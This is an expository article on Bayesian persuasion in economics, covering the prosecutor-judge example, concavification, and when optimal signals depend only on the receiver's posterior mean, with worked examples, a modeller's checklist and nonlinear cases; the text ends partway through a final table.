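# Posterior-mean persuasion: when optimal signals depend only on the expected state

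## How a sender persuades by choosing what the receiver learns

Bayesian persuasion, a part of economic theory, studies how a sender can influence a receiver's decision only by controlling what the receiver learns. Neither knows the state, a fact that affects payoffs, such as whether a defendant is guilty or how well a car suits a buyer. Both start from the same prior, a probability distribution over the possible states. The sender chooses a signal, which is a rule, set in advance, that gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, uses Bayes' rule to revise the prior into a posterior belief, and takes the action that is best under that belief.

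A sender can gain by choosing what the receiver learns, even though a rational receiver who knows that the sender designed the signal for selfish reasons will discount it accordingly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed this with a small courtroom example.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor and judge agree that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and is assumed to choose the verdict preferred by the sender, here the prosecutor. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whatever the truth.

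The prosecutor chooses a signal by designing an investigation, which includes deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report everything the investigation finds. If the investigation reveals nothing about guilt, the judge still believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and always acquits. If it fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty, the judge convicts in 30 per cent of cases.

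The best investigation lies between these. It has two possible results, g (which points to guilt) and i (which points to innocence). If the defendant is guilty, the result is always g. If the defendant is innocent, the result is g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, that gives:

| | Result g | Result i |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |
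| All (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Probability of guilt after the result | 0.5 | 0 |

After signal i, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. After signal g, the odds of guilt are exactly even and the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, despite knowing that 70 in 100 are innocent and exactly how the prosecutor designed the tests to get more convictions.

No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts only when the posterior is at least 0.5, so at least half of all convicted defendants must be guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty. The optimal signal reaches this limit because it puts no guilty defendants in the acquitted group and as many innocent people in the convicted group as the judge will tolerate. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for much more general problems.

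The prosecutor's gain depends on a commitment to report the test results truthfully. If the prosecutor could run the tests in private and then announce any result, the announcement would always be g, the judge would learn nothing from it, and every defendant would go free. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong and point to places where it roughly holds. Schools adopt coarse grading policies before they know how a given student will do. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this last example is an imperfect fit, because the prosecutor must also report what an unexpected witness reveals, whereas the model assumes that the prosecutor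 controls everything that comes to light. Where commitment fails, their calculation still gives an upper bound on the sender's gain in any communication game between the same two parties.

### Posteriors that average to the prior

The judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. By Bayes' rule, the average posterior equals the prior for every signal, so a signal that raises the probability of guilt in some cases must lower it in others. A distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior is called *Bayes plausible*.

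Kamenica and Gentzkow also show the converse, that for every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors there is a signal that produces it. The probability of sending a message in a given state equals the posterior probability of that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior probability of the state. For result g and an innocent defendant, this is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7, as in the example. The sender can therefore first choose the best distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, then use this formula to find a signal that produces it.

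With two states, one can find that best distribution on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the posterior probability of guilt, p, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A signal that leads to two posteriors gives the prosecutor a weighted average of the payoffs at those posteriors. This average is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the two points on the graph. For a prior of 0.3, the highest such line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), so the prosecutor's best expected payoff is 0.6.

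Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave closure* of the payoff, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. For the prosecutor, the closure is 2p up to p = 0.5 and 1 afterwards. Its value at the prior is the most the sender can get. Persuasion helps exactly when this value exceeds the original payoff at the prior, which for the prosecutor means any prior strictly between 0 and 0.5. This method is called concavification, and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used very similar mathematics to study repeated games. The sender does best to reveal nothing if the payoff is concave in the posterior, and to reveal everything if it is convex.

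### What goes wrong with many states

A posterior over two states is a single number. A posterior over n states consists of n probabilities that sum to one, so it has n − 1 dimensions. With three states, the payoff is a surface over a triangle, which one can still draw. With ten states, the sender has to find the concave closure of a function of nine variables. If the state can be any number in an interval, the set of posteriors has infinitely many dimensions, which is why concavification has limited applicability there, as Kolotilin observes in *Optimal information disclosure* (2018). The theorem about the concave closure remains true in all these cases, but it stops being a practical way to solve the sender's problem as the number of states grows.

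Many economic problems are simpler because only the mean of the receiver's posterior matters. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a firm decides how much a consumer can learn about a product before buying. Suppose the firm is a car dealer. The state x, between 0 and 1, measures how well the car suits the buyer and is also the buyer's utility from owning it. The buyer is risk neutral and has an alternative worth, for illustration, 0.6. The dealer gets 1 from a sale and 0 otherwise. After a test drive, the buyer may hold any of infinitely many posteriors about x, but buys if the posterior mean, z, is at least 0.6. A buyer who is sure that x is 0.7 and a buyer who thinks x is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1 both have a posterior mean of 0.7, so both buy and are worth the same to the dealer.

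This is the *linear case*, in which payoffs depend on the posterior only through its mean. It involves three separate claims that are easy to confuse.

- **About the receiver:** the receiver's choice depends only on the posterior mean.
- **About the sender:** once the receiver responds optimally, the sender's expected payoff also depends only on the posterior mean. One can then write it as a function of a single number, the reduced payoff φ(z).
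- **About the design problem:** the sender can therefore choose a distribution of posterior means, where the general problem calls for a distribution of whole posteriors.

The claim about the receiver does not imply the claim about the sender. Suppose the dealer earned 2 from a sale when the match turned out to be very good or very bad, perhaps because such buyers take more of the expensive extras, and 1 when it was middling. A buyer who is sure that x = 0.6 and a buyer who thinks x equally likely to be 0.2 or 1 have the same posterior mean, and both buy. The dealer expects 1 from the first sale and 2 from the second, so the mean no longer settles what the dealer wants. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, keep the two situations apart by name. In their "linear receiver" case the receiver's action equals the posterior mean while the sender's utility V may depend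 on the state in any way. Their "linear case" adds that V depends on the action alone. (The exact conditions on payoffs are a little wider than this.)

### What the sender chooses in the reduced problem

When both payoff claims hold, many different signals are interchangeable. In an example from Kolotilin, the state is uniform between −1 and 1, and the signal discloses the state's absolute value but not its sign, so the receiver learns that the state is either −e or e. The posterior mean is still 0 after every message, so the receiver acts as they would with no information. In the linear case, the sender can therefore treat this signal as equivalent to no signal.

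The sender cannot induce every distribution of posterior means that has the right average. Suppose the prior in the car dealer example is uniform on [0, 1], with mean 0.5. The reduced payoff φ(z) is a step at 0.6, much like the prosecutor's, and its concave closure at 0.5 has height 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. But to sell to 83 per cent of buyers, the dealer would have to leave the other 17 per cent with a posterior mean of exactly 0, which is impossible because almost every buyer's match is above 0. The true maximum is 0.8. If a share s of buyers buy, their average match cannot exceed that of the best-suited share s, which is 1 − s/2 under a uniform prior. This is at least 0.6 only if s is at most 0.8. A test drive that separates buyers with a match below 0.2 from everyone else achieves this maximum, because the average match in the larger group is exactly 0.6.

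Kamenica and Gentzkow proved in 2011 that, in the linear case, the graph of φ and its concave closure correctly show whether the sender can gain from persuasion, but that the height of the closure is only an upper bound on the sender's payoff. In their counterexample, the state is −1, 0 or 1 and the sender's payoff is the square of the expected state. The closure has height 1 everywhere, but if the prior puts any weight on 0, every signal earns strictly less than 1. The closure omits the requirement that the distribution of posterior means be a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, which means that it has the same mean and, in a precise sense, less spread.

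The difficulty does not arise in the courtroom example, where guilt is coded as 1 and innocence as 0. The posterior mean is then the probability of guilt, which determines the whole posterior, so working with means changes nothing. The reduction to means simplifies the problem, and the extra restriction binds, only when there are at least three states.

The receiver's belief after each message can be summarized by a single number, the expected state, but the signal must still depend on the actual state. The dealer's test drive, for example, gives one message when x is below 0.2 and another when it is above. A dealer who could use only the fact that the average match is 0.5 could tell the receiver nothing new. The dealer doesn't need to know x, only to choose a test drive whose outcome depends on it, just as the prosecutor orders tests without knowing who is guilty.

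### How the idea developed

The mathematics is older than the economics of persuasion. Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, traces it to David Blackwell's 1953 comparison of experiments and a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen, and credits Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz with bringing it into economics in the 1970s.

*Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) studies a sender who draws a "prospect" with two attributes, its profitability to the sender and its relevance to the receiver. The receiver accepts the prospect if its expected relevance exceeds an opportunity cost. The sender typically does best by pooling profitable prospects of low relevance with relevant ones of low profitability, which makes the receiver more willing to accept the profitable ones. The model is an early example of a case where the receiver's choice depends only on an expectation,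 but the sender also cares which prospect the receiver has accepted.

A year later Kamenica and Gentzkow developed the general theory and identified the case in which the sender's payoff "depends only on the expected state", but they left open how to find the optimal signal in that case. Kolotilin's 2018 article, which grew out of a chapter of a 2012 doctoral thesis at MIT, states the reduced problem. The sender chooses a distribution of posterior means to maximise the expected reduced payoff, subject to the prior being a mean-preserving spread of that distribution. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) was published before Kolotilin's article and describes the same set of distributions differently, representing each by a convex function, the integral of its cumulative distribution. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin,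 Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) applied the reduction to a receiver with private information about their own preferences, in a model with two actions and utilities linear in the state. They found that the sender gains nothing by tailoring the information to what the receiver reports about those preferences.

Earlier work lacked a general way to recognise a solution. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) provided one by treating the sender as a consumer who buys posterior beliefs at market prices, with the prior as an endowment. In the linear case, the price is a convex function of the posterior mean, and finding a suitable price function proves that a proposed distribution of posterior means is optimal.

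Assuming that only the mean matters has since become routine. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) defends the assumption by arguing that payoffs in applications commonly depend on a single moment of the posterior. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) keeps the assumption but limits how informative the sender's signal can be, and *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses it to study which observed choices are consistent with persuasion. Convenience is surely part of the reason the assumption is popular. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky remark that economists understand the nonlinear case far less well, and that there had been little work on whether the disclosure patterns found in the linear case also hold outside it.

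## Payoffs for which only the expected state matters

A modeller can usually tell from the payoffs alone whether a persuasion problem belongs to the linear case. The car buyer in the earlier example gets x from buying and 0.6 from walking away. Both payoffs are linear in x, so the posterior mean is enough to determine the buyer's choice.

### Straight-line payoffs

A function of the state is *affine* if its graph is a straight line, which means that it has the form c + dx. Suppose the receiver's utility from each action a is affine, so that U(a, x) = c(a) + d(a)x. The intercept and slope can differ between actions in any way. Under a posterior with mean z, the expected utility of action a is c(a) + d(a)z, whatever else is true of the posterior. The receiver therefore compares numbers that depend only on z, and picks an action a\*(z). If the sender's utility is affine too, with V(a, x) = e(a)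 + f(a)x, then the sender expects

φ(z) = e(a\*(z)) + f(a\*(z))z.

The reduced payoff φ is rarely a straight line, because it can jump or bend wherever the receiver changes action. For example, the dealer's payoff is constant at 1 with a sale and at 0 without one, but φ is a step at 0.6.

At z = 0.6 the buyer is indifferent, and could break the tie using more than the mean, for example by buying only if the message reveals x exactly. The usual convention that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour avoids this problem when V is affine, because the sender's ranking of the tied actions then also depends only on z.

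*The comparative statics of persuasion* describes the condition as risk neutrality: for each action, both parties are indifferent between a sure state and a gamble with the same mean. That description also leads to a proof of the converse. Suppose the expected payoff from some action depends on the posterior only through its mean, and write w(x) for the payoff in state x. Someone who is certain of x has posterior mean x. So does someone who thinks the state is 1 with probability x and 0 with probability 1 − x. Their expected payoffs must be equal, so

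w(x) = (1 − x)w(0) + x·w(1).

The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the payoffs at 0 and 1. Since x was arbitrary, w is affine.

*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* states this equivalence for a prior with finitely many possible states, including 0 and 1. The same comparison works in that case, applied to each possible state separately. Payoffs at states that the prior rules out can be anything, because no signal leads the receiver to think those states possible.

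### Terms that do not depend on the action

*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* puts the equivalence in terms of preferences: only the mean matters when both parties' preferences are affine in the state for every action. Applied literally to utility functions, this would exclude a very common receiver. In one version of Kolotilin's model, the receiver chooses a number y and gets −(y − x)², so wants y as close to the state as possible. For a fixed y, that is a parabola in x. But expanding it gives

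−(y − x)² = −y² + 2yx − x²,

and the only curved term in x, −x², is the same whatever the receiver does. It drops out of every comparison between actions, and the best choice is y = z. A receiver who is sure that x is 0.5 and one who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely both choose 0.5, though the second expects to do worse by 0.25. For the receiver's choice, then, the differences in utility between actions need to be affine, and the utilities themselves need not be.

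The sender's utility may also include a term λ(x) that does not depend on the action. The expected value of this term after a particular message may depend on the whole posterior. But posteriors average to the prior, so under every signal, the term's expected value averaged over all messages equals its prior expectation. The sender cannot change this average, and so can ignore the term when choosing a signal.

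Take an adviser who wants the receiver's number to exceed the true state by a fixed amount b, with utility −(y − x − b)². The receiver chooses y = z, so after a message the adviser expects

z² − E[x²] − b²,

where the expectation is under the posterior. The middle term averages to a constant, and so the adviser might as well be maximising the average of z². This is convex, so revealing everything is best. The bias b makes no difference to the signal, however large it is. The example also shows that the design problem can reduce to means when the sender's payoff after a given message does not. At z = 0.5 the adviser expects −b² if the receiver is certain and −0.25 − b² if the receiver thinks 0 and 1 equally likely.

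Adding a multiple of z to the sender's reduced payoff also leaves the optimal signals unchanged, because posterior means average to the prior mean z0 under every signal. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) can therefore assume that the reduced payoff is increasing, because adding a large enough multiple of z makes it so.

### A receiver who can only accept or reject

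With two actions, the converse above needs only an assumption about choices, not payoffs. Let h(x) be the receiver's gain from accepting rather than rejecting in state x. Suppose there is a threshold t, strictly between 0 and 1, such that the receiver accepts at every posterior with mean above t and rejects at every posterior with mean below t. Then h(x) must be proportional to x − t.

To prove it, pick one state x₁ below t and another, x₂, above it, and consider posteriors that put all their weight on these two. As weight moves from x₁ to x₂, the mean rises and the receiver switches from rejecting to accepting when it passes t. The expected gain changes continuously along the way, so it is zero when the mean is exactly t. At that point the probabilities of x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio x₂ − t to t − x₁, which gives

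(x₂ − t)h(x₁) + (t − x₁)h(x₂) = 0, or h(x₁)/(x₁ − t) = h(x₂)/(x₂ − t).

This holds for every pair of states on opposite sides of t, so the ratio h(x)/(x − t) equals the same constant k for every x ≠ t. A receiver who is almost certain that the state is t accepts if the remaining probability is on a higher state and rejects if it is on a lower one, so h(t) = 0. Hence h(x) = k(x − t) for every x, and k is positive unless the receiver is indifferent in every state.

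The threshold has to be interior. A receiver whose gain from accepting is 1 + x² accepts after every message, so the choice is a function of the mean only trivially, because it is constant.

The sender's gain from acceptance over rejection must also be affine in the state. All posteriors with a given mean above t lead to acceptance, and by the same pairwise argument, they are worth the same to the sender only if this gain is a straight line. Unlike the receiver's line, it need not cross zero at t. In an appendix to *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin and colleagues write the general two-action model with a gain of b(x − t) for the receiver and c(x − t) + d for the sender. The car dealer has c = 0 and d = 1. If b is negative, the receiver accepts low expected states and rejects high ones, but the reduction still works.

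More actions add more thresholds. The same article orders the actions and sets the gain from each over the previous one equal to a positive constant times (x minus a cutoff). A buyer choosing between no car, a basic model and a better-equipped one would switch at two values of the posterior mean, and the dealer's φ could be a step function with two jumps.

### Replacing the state by a function of it

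Some models fail these tests only because the modeller has measured the state on an inconvenient scale. In a footnote to *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin and colleagues give a wider condition that allows for this. Their receiver chooses a number y between 0 and 1. Under every posterior there is a single best choice, at the point where the expected marginal utility of raising y is zero. Write U_y(y, x) for the receiver's marginal utility and V_y(y, x) for the sender's. The problem reduces to one number if both are affine in the same function of the state, m(x):

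U_y(y, x) = p(y) + q(y)m(x)

V_y(y, x) = r(y) + s(y)m(x)

Let M be the expected value of m(x) under the posterior. The receiver's best choice solves p(y) + q(y)M = 0. Only M enters this equation, so the solution is some function y = a(M). To find the sender's payoff, add up the marginal payoffs from 0 to y:

V(y, x) = V(0, x) + R(y) + S(y)m(x),

where R and S are the integrals of r and s from 0 to y. Taking expectations and substituting the receiver's choice gives

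E[V(0, x)] + R(a(M)) + S(a(M))M.

The first term does not depend on the action, so its average is the same under every signal. The other two terms depend only on M, and together they serve as φ. The modeller can treat m(x) as the state and its distribution as the prior. The sender then chooses a distribution of M that must be a mean-preserving contraction of this prior, and the method of Dworczak and Martini applies.

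This condition can also cover a receiver who minds some mistakes more than others. Let U_y(y, x) = (x − y)/(1 + x), which puts more weight on low states. This equals 1 − (1 + y)/(1 + x), so it is affine in m(x) = 1/(1 + x). The best choice is y = 1/M − 1, where M is the expected value of m(x). A receiver certain that x = 0.5 chooses 0.5, while one who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely has M = 0.75 and chooses 1/3. Both beliefs have mean 0.5, so the choice depends on the mean of 1/(1 + x) rather than the mean of x. A sender who cares only about y also satisfies the condition, because V_y then does not depend on the state.

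If U_y(y, x) = I(x)(x − y) for a general positive weight I(x), then the best choice is E[I(x)x] / E[I(x)]. This ratio depends on two expectations, and usually it cannot be written as a function of E[m(x)] for any single function m.

When actions are discrete rather than continuous, payoff differences between actions replace marginal utilities. A single receiver with known tastes and two actions always satisfies the receiver's half of the condition, because the gain h(x) from choosing one action over the other can itself serve as m(x). The only remaining requirement is that the sender's payoff also be affine in h(x). With three or more actions, or several types of receiver, the receiver's half can fail, because the same m(x) must work for every comparison between actions and for every type.

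*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* contains a partial converse for receivers of many types. Kolotilin and colleagues consider three states and two disclosure schemes that differ for every type but leave each type equally well off. They prove that each type is equally likely to accept under both schemes if and only if the gain from accepting has the form c(t) + b(t)m(x), where t is the type. Without that form, the sender cannot infer how often each type accepts from how well off that type is.

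### An example with a square root

Let the state x be 0, 1/2 or 1. The receiver gets 0 from rejecting and √x − 0.6 from accepting, which is −0.6, about 0.107 or 0.4 in the three states respectively. The payoff from accepting rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as it might for a buyer who cares more about avoiding a terrible car than about getting a perfect one. The table compares three posteriors.

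| Posterior | Mean of x | Mean of √x | Receiver's choice | Sender earning 1 on acceptance | Sender earning x on acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain of 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.707 | Accept | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with probability 0.707, otherwise 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | Accept | 1 | 0.707 |

The first two posteriors have the same mean, but the receiver accepts under one and rejects under the other, so the mean of x cannot determine the choice. The receiver accepts exactly when the mean of √x is at least 0.6.

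If the sender earns 1 on acceptance and nothing otherwise, this relabelling restores the whole reduction. The states become 0, 0.707 and 1, and the reduced payoff is a step at 0.6. With equal weights on the three states, the prior mean of x is 0.5, but the prior mean of the relabelled state is 0.569. This is just below the threshold, so an uninformed receiver rejects.

The reduction fails for a sender who earns x on acceptance. The first and third posteriors have the same mean of √x, and both lead to acceptance, but they are worth 0.5 and 0.707 to this sender. A different relabelling would not help, because the receiver's gain is affine in m(x) only if m(x) is √x up to a change of units, and x is not affine in √x. The reduction would hold if the sender earned, say, 1 + 2√x on acceptance, because that payoff is affine in √x.

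Two numbers, the means of √x and of x, still summarise each posterior. Wang points out that any finite list of such moments can be treated as the mean of a transformed state, here the pair (√x, x). The problem can therefore still be described in terms of means, but it is harder to graph because the mean is no longer a single number.

### Why two states are always enough

If the example had only the states 0 and 1, the payoff from accepting would be −0.6 in state 0 and 0.4 in state 1. This equals x − 0.6 in both states, so the square root would make no difference. When there are only two states, the sender's and receiver's payoffs are always affine in the state, because a straight line passes through any two points. With three states, the third payoff may not lie on the line through the other two.

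When there are only two states, as in the courtroom example, the mean also determines the whole posterior, so the reduction holds even when there are complications besides payoffs.

Kolotilin has an example in which this matters. A school chooses a grading policy for a student who is either strong or weak, and an employer hires if the chance that the student is strong is at least one half. The employer also holds an interview, which gives the right answer with some known probability, say 0.7. Let z be the chance that the student is strong given the grade alone. If z is below 0.3, even a good interview is not enough. If z is 0.7 or more, the employer hires regardless. In between, the employer hires only after a good interview, which happens with probability 0.7z + 0.3(1 − z). The school's payoff is therefore

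- 0 if z is below 0.3
- 0.3 + 0.4z if z is at least 0.3 but below 0.7
- 1 if z is at least 0.7.

This is a function of z even though the employer's private information depends on what the school is disclosing. With a third, middling type of student, two grades could leave the employer with the same expected quality but different chances of a good interview.

### When the sender does not know the threshold

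With more than two states, private information is still compatible with the reduction if it is independent of the state. In the main model of *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, the receiver gets x − t from accepting, where t is the value of an outside option. The receiver knows t. The sender knows only its distribution, G, and that it is independent of x. A receiver with outside option t accepts if t is at most z, so a sender who earns 1 on acceptance has

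φ(z) = Pr(t ≤ z) = G(z).

The reduced payoff φ is thus the cumulative distribution G of the receiver's outside option. If the dealer is sure that the buyer's alternative is worth 0.6, G jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.6, and φ is the earlier step function. If the dealer thinks the alternative is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, φ rises linearly from 0 at z = 0.4 to 1 at z = 0.8. If G is uniform on [0, 1], φ(z) = z, and every signal gives the sender the same expected payoff, z0.

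The sender can also care about the receiver. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin and colleagues give the sender 1 + ρ(x − t) on acceptance, where ρ is the weight on the receiver's gain. For a posterior mean of z, the sender adds this up over the types who accept. If G has density g,

φ(z) = ∫₀ᶻ [1 + ρ(z − t)]g(t) dt = G(z) + ρ∫₀ᶻ G(t) dt,

where the second step is integration by parts. The state enters the sender's utility directly, but in a straight line, so z is still enough. In the uniform case this gives z + ρz²/2, and a sender with positive ρ is no longer indifferent, because the function is convex.

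The same formula also works for a group of people. The article applies it to a government that decides which media outlets may operate. G is the distribution of citizens' thresholds for supporting the government, so the share who support it is G(z). The government's benefit is still a function of z however it values that share, for example if it cares mainly about having a majority.

A receiver who privately knows a threshold t and says yes or no is equivalent to one who picks a cutoff y and accepts whenever t is below it. The marginal utility of raising the cutoff is (x − y)g(y), which is affine in the state x. If the outside option t were correlated with the state, its density would also depend on x, and the marginal utility would become (x − y)g(y | x), which is generally not affine in x. A car dealer would face this problem if buyers who were a good match for the car also tended to have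 better alternatives.

Kolotilin notes that the reduction extends to receivers with more than two actions if private information is independent of the state, both utilities are linear in the state, and some continuity assumptions hold. With two actions, the sender gains nothing by tailoring information to the receiver's reports, but Kolotilin and colleagues show that tailoring can help with three or more, even though the mean still summarises each message.

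### Accidents at one prior

A model can appear to depend only on the posterior mean because of its particular prior. For example, if the prior allows only the states 0 and 1, the square-root receiver accepts when the posterior mean is at least 0.6. If the prior allows only 0 and 1/2, the receiver accepts when the probability of 1/2 is at least 0.849, which is a posterior mean of 0.424. Each case is a valid linear model, as is every two-state model, but no single φ works for both because the threshold changes while the receiver's preferences stay the same.

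With finitely many states, whether only the expected state matters depends on which states are possible, not on their exact prior probabilities. If every state has positive prior probability, the sender can produce any given posterior with positive probability by sending a suitable message rarely enough. So if the condition fails at any posterior, some signal will reveal the failure. A particular signal may not reveal it. Under full disclosure, for example, the square-root receiver rejects at 0 and accepts at 1/2 and 1, as would a receiver with a threshold of 0.4 for the mean.

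A model with the wrong receiver payoff can still give the right answer for some priors. Suppose the sender earns x on acceptance and the prior probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The square-root receiver accepts without any information, and the sender gets 0.7, the most possible. A model that mistakenly sets the receiver's gain from accepting to x − 0.6 also predicts acceptance and a payoff of 0.7. If the probabilities are instead 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the true maximum is 0.4, which full disclosure achieves. The mistaken model gives a maximum of 0.3, because in that model the receiver loses by accepting at 1/2, so the sender can get acceptance there only by pooling that state with 1.

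### A checklist for modellers

1. List the states that have positive prior probability. If there are only two, the reduction holds and the remaining checks are unnecessary.
2. Choose one action as a baseline and subtract its payoff, state by state, from the payoff of every other action. Do this separately for the receiver and the sender.
3. Look for one function m(x) in which all the receiver's differences are affine. Try m(x) = x first. With two actions and known tastes, the receiver's gain from accepting will always do.
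4. Check that the sender's differences are affine in the same m(x). Actions that the receiver never takes can be left out.
5. If the receiver has private information, check that it is independent of the state and that the same m(x) works for every type. Then average the sender's payoff over types.
6. Make sure that the rule for breaking ties uses nothing about the posterior except the mean of m(x).
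7. Try to break the result with numbers. Take two posteriors with the same mean of m(x), such as a sure state and a gamble between a lower and a higher one, and compare the receiver's choices and the sender's expected payoffs net of the baseline. A single mismatch is enough to reject that m(x).
8. If everything passes, use m(x) as the state and its distribution as the prior, and write φ as a function of its posterior mean.

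## Payoffs for which the expected state is not enough

A model can fail the checklist because of the sender's payoff or the receiver's. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin and colleagues study both cases in a model where the state x and the receiver's action y are numbers.

### A sender who cares about the state

Suppose the receiver chooses y = z, as in the linear case, but the sender gets w(x)y. For example, y might be the probability that the receiver accepts an offer, and w(x) the sender's profit from acceptance in state x. After each message, the sender's expected payoff is z times the average of w(x), which the mean of x does not determine.

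Take two states, x₁ < x₂, with probabilities r and 1 − r. If the sender reveals which of them is true instead of pooling them, the expected payoff changes by

r(1 − r)(w(x₂) − w(x₁))(x₂ − x₁).

If w is increasing, this is positive for every pair, and full disclosure is optimal. If w is decreasing, the sender prefers pooling any two states to separating them, because pooling makes the receiver more willing to accept in the lower state, where acceptance is more profitable for the sender.

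Kolotilin and colleagues solve an example with w(x) = 1/x, where x lies between 1/e (about 0.37) and e (about 2.72) and has density 1/(2x). A receiver who is certain that x = 1.25 and one who thinks 0.5 and 2 equally likely both choose 1.25. The sender gets 1 from the first and expects about 1.56 from the second. The best signal pools each state x with 1/x in equal proportions.

Pooling each state x with 1/x is optimal for a sender whose payoff is y/x. The receiver's action y equals the posterior mean of x, so x − y averages to zero after every message, and adding y(x − y) to the sender's payoff leaves its expected value unchanged. For a given x, the sum y/x + y(x − y) is largest at y = (x + 1/x)/2, so no signal can beat one that induces this action in every state. Pooling x with 1/x does so because (x + 1/x)/2 is the mean of the pair. The sender's expected payoff is about 1.41, compared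 with 1.38 from revealing nothing and 1 from revealing everything.

### A receiver who weights states unequally

Suppose the sender cares only about y, but the receiver's marginal utility is I(x)(x − y), with positive weights I(x). The receiver then chooses y = E[I(x)x] / E[I(x)].

Let the states be 0, 1/2 and 1, with weights 1, 1 and 3. If the receiver thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, the action is

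(0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.75.

A receiver who is certain of 1/2 chooses 0.5. Both posteriors have mean 0.5.

Relabelling each state x as m(x) does not make the receiver's action depend only on the mean. Suppose it did, with m scaled so that m(0) = 0 and m(1) = 1. The receiver chooses 0.5 when certain that the state is 1/2, and also when the state is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so m(1/2) would have to be 1/4. The receiver chooses 0.75 when 0 and 1 are equally likely, which gives m(x) a mean of 1/2. But the receiver also chooses 0.75 when the state is 1/2 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, where the mean of m(x) is 7/16 rather than 1/2, so no single m(x) fits all four posteriors.

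This receiver behaves like an ordinary one with a distorted prior, obtained by multiplying each state's prior probability by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If the true prior is uniform, the distorted prior puts probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on the three states. The receiver's action is the posterior mean under the distorted prior. Up to a constant factor, the sender's true expected payoff is the expectation of V(y)/I(x) under this prior. The problem is therefore equivalent to one with an ordinary receiver and a sender whose payoff also depends on the state.

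### A receiver who responds to a quantile

Suppose a project succeeds if x is at least t, and only the receiver knows t. The receiver undertakes the project if the probability of success is at least κ. The action y is the highest t at which the receiver would go ahead, which is a quantile of the posterior. If κ = 1/2, y is the median, with ties broken upwards in the sender's favour.

Posteriors with the same mean can have very different medians. In each of the following cases, the mean is 0.5. A receiver certain of 0.5 chooses 0.5, one who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely chooses 1, and one who puts probability 0.6 on 1/6 and 0.4 on 1 chooses 1/6.

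With a uniform prior on [0, 1] and κ = 1/2, Kolotilin and colleagues find it optimal to pool each state x with 1 − x in equal proportions. The receiver always chooses the higher state of the pair, so the action is uniform between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. Revealing everything or nothing would give an average of 0.5.

The proof is similar to the one that bounds the prosecutor's convictions. To induce an action of at least y, a message must leave at least half the probability on states of at least y, so the probability of such an action is at most twice the prior probability of those states. The pairing reaches this limit for every y above 0.5, so it is optimal for any sender who prefers higher actions, however much they value each increase.

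### Two states per message are always enough

For problems like these, Kolotilin and colleagues replace the reduction to means with a different simplification. They make four assumptions:

1. The sender's utility V and the receiver's marginal utility U_y are smooth functions (three times differentiable).
2. Whatever the receiver believes, expected utility has a single peak in y.
3. For each state there is an action at which the receiver's marginal utility is zero.
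4. The sender always prefers higher actions, and the receiver gains more from raising y in higher states.

The quantile receiver violates the first assumption, because marginal utility jumps at x = y, but is a limit of receivers who satisfy it.

Under the first three assumptions, the sender never needs a message that leaves more than two states possible. The receiver chooses y when the expected marginal utility at y is zero, which is a single linear equation in the posterior probabilities. Any posterior that satisfies this equation is a mixture of posteriors that also satisfy it and have at most two states each. The sender can therefore split any message into messages that each leave at most two states possible, without changing the receiver's action in any state.

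The weighted receiver shows how this works. Suppose there are 27 cases, nine in each state, and the sender's payoff is y.

| Signal | Cases in states 0, 1/2 and 1 | Action | Average action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information | 9, 9, 9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Split into pairs | 9, 0, 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | 0, 9, 2 | 0.7 | |
| Split, then move one case | 9, 0, 6 | 0.667 | 0.704 |
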